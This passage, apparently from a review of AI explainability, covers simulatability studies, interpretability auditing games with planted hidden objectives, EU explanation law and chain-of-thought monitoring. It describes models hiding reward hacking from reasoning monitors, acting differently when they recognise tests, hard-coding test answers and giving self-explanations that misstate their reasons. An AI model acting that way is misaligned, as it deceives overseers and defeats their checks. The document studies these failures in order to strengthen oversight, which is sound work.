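where ξ is the largest error they will tolerate. This is Woodward's what-if test with a stated margin of error. Madsen and colleagues add that the interventions must be of a kind that the model met in training, which addresses the problem of unnatural states. They also require that the cited variables take part in the computation, that their names are accurate, and that together they account for a stated share of the output.

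Just before Steerling-8B scores possible words, it divides its activations into three parts. One represents more than 33,000 named concepts, such as "sports", another represents about three times as many unnamed concepts that emerged in training, and the third is a remainder. Each word's logit is the sum of the contributions from all three parts. Suppose "goal" has a logit of 9, of which "sports" contributes 4, and "vote" has a logit of 7, of which "sports" contributes 0.5. These contributions imply that without "sports" the logits would be 5 and 6.5, so "vote" would score higher. An engineer can test this by removing the concept.

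For this kind of change the prediction is exact, because the last step only adds. But the exactness comes partly from Guide Labs defining the remainder as whatever the concepts leave over. The three parts therefore always add up to the original activations, however well or badly the concepts describe them. If an engineer removed "sports" and the model then recalculated the remainder, the new remainder would include what had been removed, and no logit would change. The prediction holds only if the engineer keeps the remainder fixed. This is the same kind of cancellation as between u and w, and again the algebra can't show that the model relies on the concept.

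Training has to create that connection. Guide Labs trained the concepts on labelled text and randomly deleted parts of the remainder so that the model couldn't rely on it too heavily. By the company's measure, concepts in the final model accounted for 89.3% of the size of the contributions to each output. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so the share a person could read is smaller. A language model rated how well a concept's favoured words matched its name, at an average of 3.81 out of 5.

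The exact prediction is also limited to one word. If that word changes, everything the model writes afterwards may change too, and the sum for the original word no longer helps predict it. Steerling-8B also scores the words of the prompt, using integrated gradients with a special blank token as the baseline. The model learned to fill in blanks during training, so a prompt with a word blanked out is a familiar kind of input. This meets the condition on training, but an integrated-gradients score can still differ from the effect of removing the word.

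Steering is a harder test, because it adds a concept's direction in earlier layers and lets the rest of the network respond. After the main phase of training, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered the model. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having been steered during training. They then trained it on examples in which they added a concept's direction and rewarded the model for using related words. On 72 randomly chosen concepts, the average score for expressing the concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. This training makes steering more dependable, but a learned response to steering doesn't show that the model uses the concept in the same way without it.

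An overseer gets these explanations only by using this model. Guide Labs reports that the model scores about 10 percent below similar models on average but used much less computing power in training. The gap is wider on some tests, such as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where it answered 46.4 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 65.4 percent for Llama 3 8B.

Accurate numerical predictions also don't guarantee that a concept's name is right. Madsen and colleagues describe a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. An overseer could use its score to predict exactly how much a word's logit would fall if engineers removed the concept, without knowing that this would also remove information about gender.

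## Studies with people who must predict or correct a model

Guide Labs checks an explanation's numerical prediction against what the altered model does. Experimenters can run the same check on a person's predictions, which applies Woodward's test to the reader of the explanation. They show someone an input, the model's output and an explanation, then change the input and ask the person to predict the new output. Researchers call success at this task simulatability.

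### Measuring what an explanation adds

People can often guess a model's output without any explanation, so a high score alone proves little. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the usual remedy, which is to ask twice. Let x be the original input, y the model's output, x′ the altered input and e the explanation. The predictor first answers from x, y and x′ alone, and then from x, y, e and x′. The explanation's contribution is the difference in accuracy:

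gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Someone who is already right 90 percent of the time can gain at most 10 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

Consider again the bank's model that approves everyone who earns at least $35,000 and looks at nothing else. It has refused an applicant who earns $32,000 and has no car, and a loan officer must predict its decisions on 20 altered copies of the application. In one set of copies, income and car ownership usually go together, as they might among real applicants: 16 of the 20 have either both a car and a high enough income or neither. In the other set, only one thing changes. Ten copies add a car, and ten raise the income to $36,000. The officer's correct predictions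 might be:

| What the officer goes by | Income and car usually go together | Only one changes |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 | 12 |
| "The model approves car owners" | 16 | 0 |
| "The model approves incomes of at least $35,000" | 20 | 20 |
| "The model approves when 7x − 245 ≥ 0" (x is income in thousands) | 14 | 14 |

In the first set, the rule about cars has a gain of 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 and a normalized gain of 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, although the model ignores cars. In the second set, the rule's gain is −0.60. A simulatability test can therefore show that an explanation is merely correlational only if the altered inputs separate the factor the explanation cites from the factor the model uses.

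The formula in the last row is exactly true of the model, but an officer in a hurry makes mistakes with it. A person's score alone doesn't show whether an explanation is false or too hard to use quickly, so experimenters can have a computer apply each one. With the rule about cars, the computer would still get every copy in the second set wrong, because the rule is false of the model. With the formula, it would get them all right, which would show that people make mistakes because they can't use the formula quickly enough.

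### Five methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first tests designed to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions. Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics predicted the outputs of two networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000.

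In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a network's behaviour and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and its output and predicted the output for an altered version of that input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The counterfactual test is closer to what an overseer asks about a single decision.

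In some earlier experiments, the explanation gave away the answer. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one in which people predicted a model's output from the explanation alone, which makes it hard to tell whether the explanation was useful or just revealed the output. Hase and Bansal tested people on different inputs from the ones used in the explanations. They also chose inputs so that a person who guessed the correct label every time would match the model only half the time.

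They compared five methods. LIME fits a simple equation to the model's outputs on altered copies of one input, much as CLEAR does. Anchor looks for a condition, such as the presence of a word, under which the output almost always stays the same. The prototype method shows a similar known case with scores for the features that matter to the resemblance, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that flips the output. A composite method combines all four. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

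| Method | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both networks. Only LIME on census data and the prototype method in the counterfactual test had effects statistically distinguishable from zero. Even these two results may be due to chance, because one in twenty comparisons will pass the usual threshold by chance and the table contains twenty. No group repeated a test without explanations, so some of the gains may come from seeing the same questions twice.

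LIME did best on census data, which is still suggestive. Its weights come from altering the input and observing the output, and a reader can easily apply them to a short list of named facts about a person. Applying them to a sentence is harder. One network labelled a review beginning "A bittersweet film, simple in form" as positive, but labelled it negative after an edit that changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". Only 7 of 13 predictions made with explanations were right. LIME's weights for the changed words were so small that the edit should not have changed the label, but it did. Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive label. That may have been true, but it applied only to reviews containing the word, so it could not be used to answer a what-if question about this edit.

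Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. The ratings did not detectably predict whether a student would answer correctly afterward. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 points. Overseers' ratings of explanations may therefore be a poor measure of how much the explanations help them.

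### Models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its own answer in words, which are easier to read than weights. However, the explanation is also an output of the model and may not describe what the answer depended on. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it answered "no".

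Chen and colleagues tested explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions of general knowledge. Paid annotators who had passed an exam on the task read an explanation and decided what answer, if any, it implied to a related question. The explanations implied an answer to about 59 percent of the related questions. For those questions, the annotators' prediction matched the model's actual answer 77 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the model and on whether it wrote the explanation before or after answering.

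The annotators had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and could use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. Most mismatches therefore suggest that an explanation was false of the model, rather than that people had failed to understand it. As a check, Chen and colleagues made the models justify the answer they had not chosen, and the share of matches fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. The study didn't measure how much the explanations improved predictions, because nobody made predictions without them.

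People in the experiment also rated how convincing each explanation was, based on its factual accuracy and coherence. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.012) with how well the explanation predicted the model's other answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to produce explanations people like may not make the explanations more accurate about the model.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, supplied the missing comparison using the same collection of questions. They had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of them, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

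Hong and Roth regard the increase in accuracy as a modest benefit, but they caution that a study of this size can't measure small effects well. Accuracy rose most, by six points, when they altered the question by adding background facts, and fell slightly when GPT-3.5 wrote the alterations. The increase in confidence is more worrying for oversight, because someone who becomes much surer after reading an explanation, but is right about as often as before, will be less inclined to check the model.

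Volunteers did well when the explanation stated a criterion that the model also applied to the new question. Their comments show two ways an explanation can fail. Some explanations didn't mention the condition that the new question changed, and one of these left a volunteer unsure whether the model would still think a dealer could buy a Boeing 737. Others led volunteers away from a correct first guess. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

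### When an AI stands in for the person

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a language model make the predictions. Chen and colleagues did this for their second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer. They had found that GPT-4 agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

Hong and Roth's results are less reassuring because they suggest that an explanation that helps an AI predictor may do little for a human overseer. Explanations raised the accuracy of their weaker AI judge by about 31 points on average and that of their stronger one by about 15, but raised people's accuracy by only two. The comparison isn't exact, because the AI judges also read explanations by two other models. Part of the judges' gain may also come from guessing more often. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only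 40.5 percent on one set of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than chance and suggests that declining to guess counted as an error. But on the questions that people also answered, the AI judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60 percent of the time.

The largest recent study of self-explanations relies entirely on AI predictors. Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted the decision on a second case from the same real dataset, which differed from the first in at most two features. Self-explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that wrote them. The normalized gain, which is the share of otherwise wrong predictions that the explanations corrected, was 11 to 37 percent.

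Using real cases keeps the changes plausible. But when two features change at once, an explanation that cites the wrong one can still lead to the right prediction, as the rule about cars did. Changing only one feature is a more precise test, and one of Mayne and colleagues' moral dilemmas nearly does this. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take action when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Its decision depended on the victims' sex, so the principle it had stated did not describe how it chose.

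Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled all five predictors in this way. Many such cases can occur despite an average gain, and Mayne and colleagues accept that an average gain may not give enough assurance where a single error is dangerous.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another company or family that had given the same answer. For the three strongest GPT-5 models, the normalized gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 percent, and for other families it fell by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. They take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. But another model's explanation still provides most of the benefit. Much of what a predictor learns from a self-explanation may be which facts a capable model would probably consider relevant, rather than what this model's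 decision depended on.

A further difficulty is that an AI predictor that knows a great deal about language models may work out the answer without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds that "LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations", in the words of its subtitle. The round without explanations removes some of this effect by setting a higher baseline, but the higher baseline also leaves less room for a good explanation to improve the predictions.

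### Shortcuts that nobody has pointed out

An overseer must also notice when a model is unfit for use, but may not know what kind of fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed this reliance by intervening on images that lacked the cue. When they added it, faulty models switched to the associated label more than 85 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for normal models.

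They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for deployment. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about the possible cues and left the other uninformed. Participants judged the models with the help of one of these:

- a saliency map;
- scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a model's predictions depend on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes;
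- the training images that had most influenced the output;
- the model's predictions alone, as a control.

None of the three explanations helped uninformed participants detect the fault. Among those who knew about the cues, only TCAV helped, and only with cues that were visible in the image.

Because both groups saw the same kinds of explanation, the design can show whether knowing what to look for makes an explanation useful. This knowledge did make TCAV useful. TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought to name, so it is much better for checking whether a model depends on stripes than for finding out what the model depends on. Knowing the cue was not enough to make saliency maps useful, partly because of the maps themselves. Adebayo and colleagues' measurements showed that the maps could highlight a visible tag both when a faulty model relied on it and when a normal model did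 not, so a participant who rejected every model with a highlighted tag would have rejected sound models too. On images without the tag, the maps gave no conclusive sign that anything was wrong.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict, arguing that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a way to score how well different kinds of explanation do this. The score measures whether an explanation contains evidence of a cue, not whether a person would notice it. The same applies to *ConSim* (2025), which tests concept-based explanations by having a language model read them and predict a classifier's outputs.

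Medical experts improved the knee X-ray system by correcting its concepts, but those concepts had familiar medical meanings. None of these studies gave people a circuit, which would need much more translation into familiar terms. An untrained reader who knows that three attention heads restore a model's preference for the right name cannot predict from this which name the model will output in the next sentence.

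### Auditors with interpretability tools

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden fault, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective in a 2025 game. In another game, human auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. These games involve too few teams to show which tools made the difference, and nobody can repeat a game with people who have learned the answer.

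Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They built 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5 percent of audits succeeded.

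Interpretability tools helped only with the easiest targets, which were models that had learned the behaviour by reading documents about it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. With these models, the five tools raised success from 40.2 percent to an average of 46.9 percent. With models that had received the stronger training, the tools lowered success by more than three percentage points. The best tool overall used a second AI to write many varied openings of texts for the model to continue, without examining the model's internals, and success rose to 58.0 percent.

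Individual audits show why a tool can help or fail. In a model with a planted bias against AI regulation, sparse autoencoder features related to regulation and criticism of government led the auditing agent to ask about AI policy. It found the bias in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. Another model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The features correctly pointed to competitive programming problems, but instead of following this up, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

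Steering towards honesty failed for the opposite reason. The tool added a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers, and the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent. The success rate alone would not distinguish such cases, but Sheshadri and colleagues can tell them apart because they know what they planted and can compare it with both the tool's output and the agent's guess.

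A human auditor or a stronger AI might have made better use of the clue about programming. Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to make fuller use of what a tool reveals as they improve. But this would not make a tool useful if the evidence it provides is false.

### Predicting what an edit will do

Naming a model's bias is easier than saying why it gave a particular answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the ability to explain particular answers, using faults that nobody had planted. They had an AI agent search for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and find its cause by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B was shown a function called randomNum(10, 2), which returns numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 responses it gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a"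 and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names had helped cause it.

A second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour substantially, given the original conversation and a description of the edit. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations in words, or a network that answers questions about them. Karvonen and colleagues removed edits that had changed several things at once, so that a tool could not score well by identifying something that only accompanied the cause.

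None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 possible edits for Gemma, the AUROC stayed within about 0.01 of its level without tools, regardless of the number of tool calls or the amount of text examined. Other AI predictors did no better. The tools did affect individual answers, but they misled about as often as they helped.

The likely reason is the difference between observing and intervening. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the written descriptions of activations stated a causal link only 0.6 percent of the time. The predictor had to guess at causes from what appeared together. It could not patch or steer the model, because doing so would nearly have given it the answer. The result therefore counts against these correlational findings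 as explanations of single outputs, but does not test interventional ones.

The same kinds of tool had helped to find planted faults, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest why. A planted fault often shows up in the activations as a concept that is out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. An auditor who notices the concept can test it by questioning the model, as the agent in *AuditBench* did with the features about regulation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is visible in the prompt, but it is hard to tell which part of the prompt mattered.

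An overseer who can rerun the model can do that better by editing the prompt than by using any of these tools. Finding and confirming a cause this way cost Karvonen and colleagues one or two dollars per case. But simple prompt edits can't answer some questions, such as whether a model behaved well only because it treated the prompt as a possible test without saying so. People most want to rely on a reading of the model's activations in these cases.

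## Deployed systems and legal duties to explain

An engineer who can rerun a model can often edit the prompt to find out what an output depended on. Someone whose application the model refused can't do this and must rely on what the company tells them. European Union law requires companies to explain some of these decisions, and in 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what the explanation must contain. Developers of large AI models also publish findings about how their models work, which can affect decisions about training and release.

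### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. Her complaint led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. Dun & Bradstreet had told the woman that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In 2019, an Austrian federal court held that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The agency told her nothing more, the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and she went to court again.

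Knowing that several factors have equal weight is not enough to answer a what-if question. Suppose the score is the average of three values between 0 and 100, for age, address and sex, and the phone company refuses anyone who scores below 60. A customer with values of 70, 20 and 60 scores 50. With an address worth 50, she would have scored 60 and got the contract, but she can't calculate that without knowing what value the agency gives each address. The Vienna court's appointed expert asked for the missing information: the data used, the formula, the value of each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value.

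Worse, the Vienna court found clear signs that the agency's explanation was false, because the score the agency had sent the woman showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month. Buijsman's definition requires an explanation to give the right output for the actual case before anyone considers other cases, and this one apparently did not.

### What the explanation must contain

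The CJEU held that the woman has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation therefore has to be true of how the system works, and the person who receives it has to be able to use it. A decision tree that imitates a credit model but relies on a factor the model ignores would seem to fail the first requirement, however well it predicts the model's outputs. The court also said that a company can't meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail, because the recipient couldn't use either as an explanation.

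They also suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could accept a statement of "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. Such a statement answers a what-if question about changes to the data that the agency enters into its system, so the agency can find the answer by changing an entry and recalculating the score.

The judges made this suggestion cautiously and left the decision to the Vienna court. A credit score with a handful of factors is also much easier to describe in this way than the output of a large neural network. The judges didn't specify how many variations a company must report. White and Garcez would object to reporting only one, such as "you would have been accepted at another address", because it doesn't show how much the address counted or whether its effect depended on age.

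Another part of the judgment sets a higher standard by requiring that the explanation let people understand which of their personal data the company used. Sara's suburb counted against her, although the counterfactual method listed only her income and savings. A bank that gave her only this list would have answered two what-if questions correctly but would not have met the standard, because it used her address without telling her.

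The main purpose of the right is to let people contest a decision, so an answer can be valuable even if it identifies something they can't change. A woman can't change her sex to improve her score, but if the system would have accepted a man with otherwise identical data, she may have grounds for a complaint.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the woman must be able to check that the explanation is accurate. Its expert had proposed giving her a list of scores that the agency calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers. Such a list would be observational evidence, useful mainly if it included people who differed from her in only one factor. The CJEU did not include such a check in the right to an explanation. But it ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret, or because it concerns other people, must show it to the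 data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An official who has the formula could test a what-if statement directly by changing only the address.

### Overseers and applicants under the AI Act

The GDPR right may not help someone if a loan officer refused their application after weighing a model's score against other evidence, since a computer did not make that decision alone. Two articles of the EU's AI Act, published in 2024, address such cases. Both apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants.

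Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

For several of these tasks, such as stopping the system, a good indicator is enough. Even "interpret" is ambiguous. If a credit model outputs 0.3, an officer who knows that about three in ten such applicants fail to repay has interpreted the number correctly, but can't say whether the model would have given a different number if the applicant's income were different. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools but doesn't require them to answer what-if questions. An explanation might also help with one of these tasks and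 hinder another. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations made people much more confident in their predictions of a model's answers but barely more accurate, which is likely to produce automation bias.

Article 86 lets someone who suffers a serious adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system's output demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. When a person makes the final decision, explaining the system's role involves a what-if question, such as whether a loan officer would have approved the loan if the model had recommended approval. Rerunning the model can't answer this. Suppose officers refuse 95 of every 100 applications that the model recommends refusing. The recommendation may have decided nearly all of these cases, or the officers might have refused 90 of them anyway. A bank could find out how much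 the recommendations usually affect decisions by hiding them from officers for a random sample of applications. To explain a single decision, it would still have to rely largely on the officer's own account.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the EU amended the Act in June 2026 to give providers of systems like these 16 more months, until 2 December 2027. Article 14's obligation to provide for human oversight is unchanged in substance and now applies from that date. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mainly gave more time to comply.

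It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The original Act's general timetable set its start date as 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the main rules for those systems have been postponed. For now, a refused applicant can more safely rely on the GDPR and the judgment on phone contracts. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

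### A penalty on written reasoning

Neither law is meant to help developers decide, before they release a model, whether to believe their own evidence that it behaves well. One source of such evidence is chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before answering. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, though they accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. They also warn that the method may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

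Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a decision that did damage in a small training run, which was not part of any production model. Models sometimes learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For instance, a model might write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

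During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

We can combine these figures if we assume that the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to the suspicious features. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the results would then be:

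| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Frequency of hacking-related words (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

An overseer who judged by the wording alone would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had risen by about a quarter. One who recognized every mention of a shortcut in the reasoning would have done better, but would still have missed about four times as many shortcuts at the end as at the start. The number of mentioned shortcuts in the table fell by only about 10 percent, so the model's failure to mention some shortcuts can't explain most of the drop in wording. The model may have kept describing many of its shortcuts, but in fewer or milder words. If so, a monitor that searches for keywords would lose more of its value than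 one that follows the reasoning.

The penalty changed an indicator without reducing what that indicator was meant to track, as when the engineers in the earlier example forced down the activation that a probe read.

In a comparable Google run, the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the frequency of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This comparison makes the finding about wording interventional, although nobody had planned the intervention. It supports the claim that the wording would not have declined without the penalty. It is weaker evidence about the shortcuts themselves. Models can learn more shortcuts as training goes on, so the 26 percent increase might have occurred without the penalty.

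The result also does not show that written reasoning has no influence on what a model does. Training changes weights throughout a network, so a model that has learned to write less about shortcuts may also have learned to reach them in another way. To find out whether a solution depended on a sentence in the reasoning, engineers would have to edit the sentence, let the model continue from there, and see whether the solution changed.

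The count of silent shortcuts is also uncertain. Researchers can't identify them from the reasoning, so they have to look for signs in the solutions, and those signs are indicators too. If the signs revealed every shortcut the model mentioned but only half of those it didn't, the 46 silent shortcuts in the table would really be 92, and the silent share at the end would be 92 out of 172, or 53 percent.

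Google analysed the run to estimate the effect of training a model on its written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's wider approach to safety and security on 13 October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. One small run is weak evidence for a general rule against such training, but the case for avoiding it doesn't need much more. Developers who don't train on the reasoning can still penalize the shortcuts they find in solutions, and they keep an indicator they might otherwise lose without noticing.

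### Subtracting a direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic had a different reason to doubt its evidence, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations as it ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 percent. This finding is interventional and concerns the finished model, whereas Google observed what happened after a change in training.

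The finding cast doubt on the clean test results, but Anthropic still released the model. The decision was consistent with the finding because the 8 percent figure came from test scenarios, which developers often design to elicit misbehavior, and from an altered model that no user will encounter. It therefore doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves for its users. An overseer would need to know how the unaltered model acts when it treats a situation as real. The experiment suggests that this behavior may be worse than the original tests implied, but it doesn't show how much worse.

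The average doesn't explain any single output either. If an overseer wants to know why the model refused to help with fraud in one test, engineers can rerun that test with the direction subtracted. If the model then helps, its refusal depended on something along that direction. The rerun alone doesn't show that this something is "recognition of the test".

### When companies assess their own models

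The public learns of such evidence mostly from reports that developers write about their own models. Developers choose which investigations to describe, and a successful one is more appealing to report than a probe that misled its users or a circuit that nobody could apply. We therefore can't infer from two striking cases how often interpretability findings improve a decision. To estimate that, we would need to know how many investigations a company began and what it would have decided without them.

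Companies can also fail to measure something that affects how much their evidence can be trusted. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its chain of thought better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures this ability, didn't exist yet. The more control a model has over its written reasoning, the less an overseer can infer from the absence of a warning sign. This doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro hid anything, but an overseer who relied on its reasoning at the time would have been making an untested assumption.

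It is too early to count on findings about a model's internals to avoid this problem, even though a model can't simply reword its activations. One concern behind *Understanding AI from the Inside* is that current mechanistic methods may not be suitable or sufficient for crucial failures that behavioural and correlational methods handle badly. Deception is the obvious example, and the one for which an overseer would most want independent evidence.

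Developers also have a commercial interest in the conclusion, as Dun & Bradstreet did. The Vienna court appointed an expert rather than rely on the agency's account of its system, and the expert asked for the formula and enough other scores to check it. An outside evaluator could do something similar for a language model by repeating Google's comparison with new training runs, or by subtracting Anthropic's direction on prompts that Anthropic had not chosen. The first would require access to the training process and the second access to the model's activations, neither of which ordinary readers of a safety report have.
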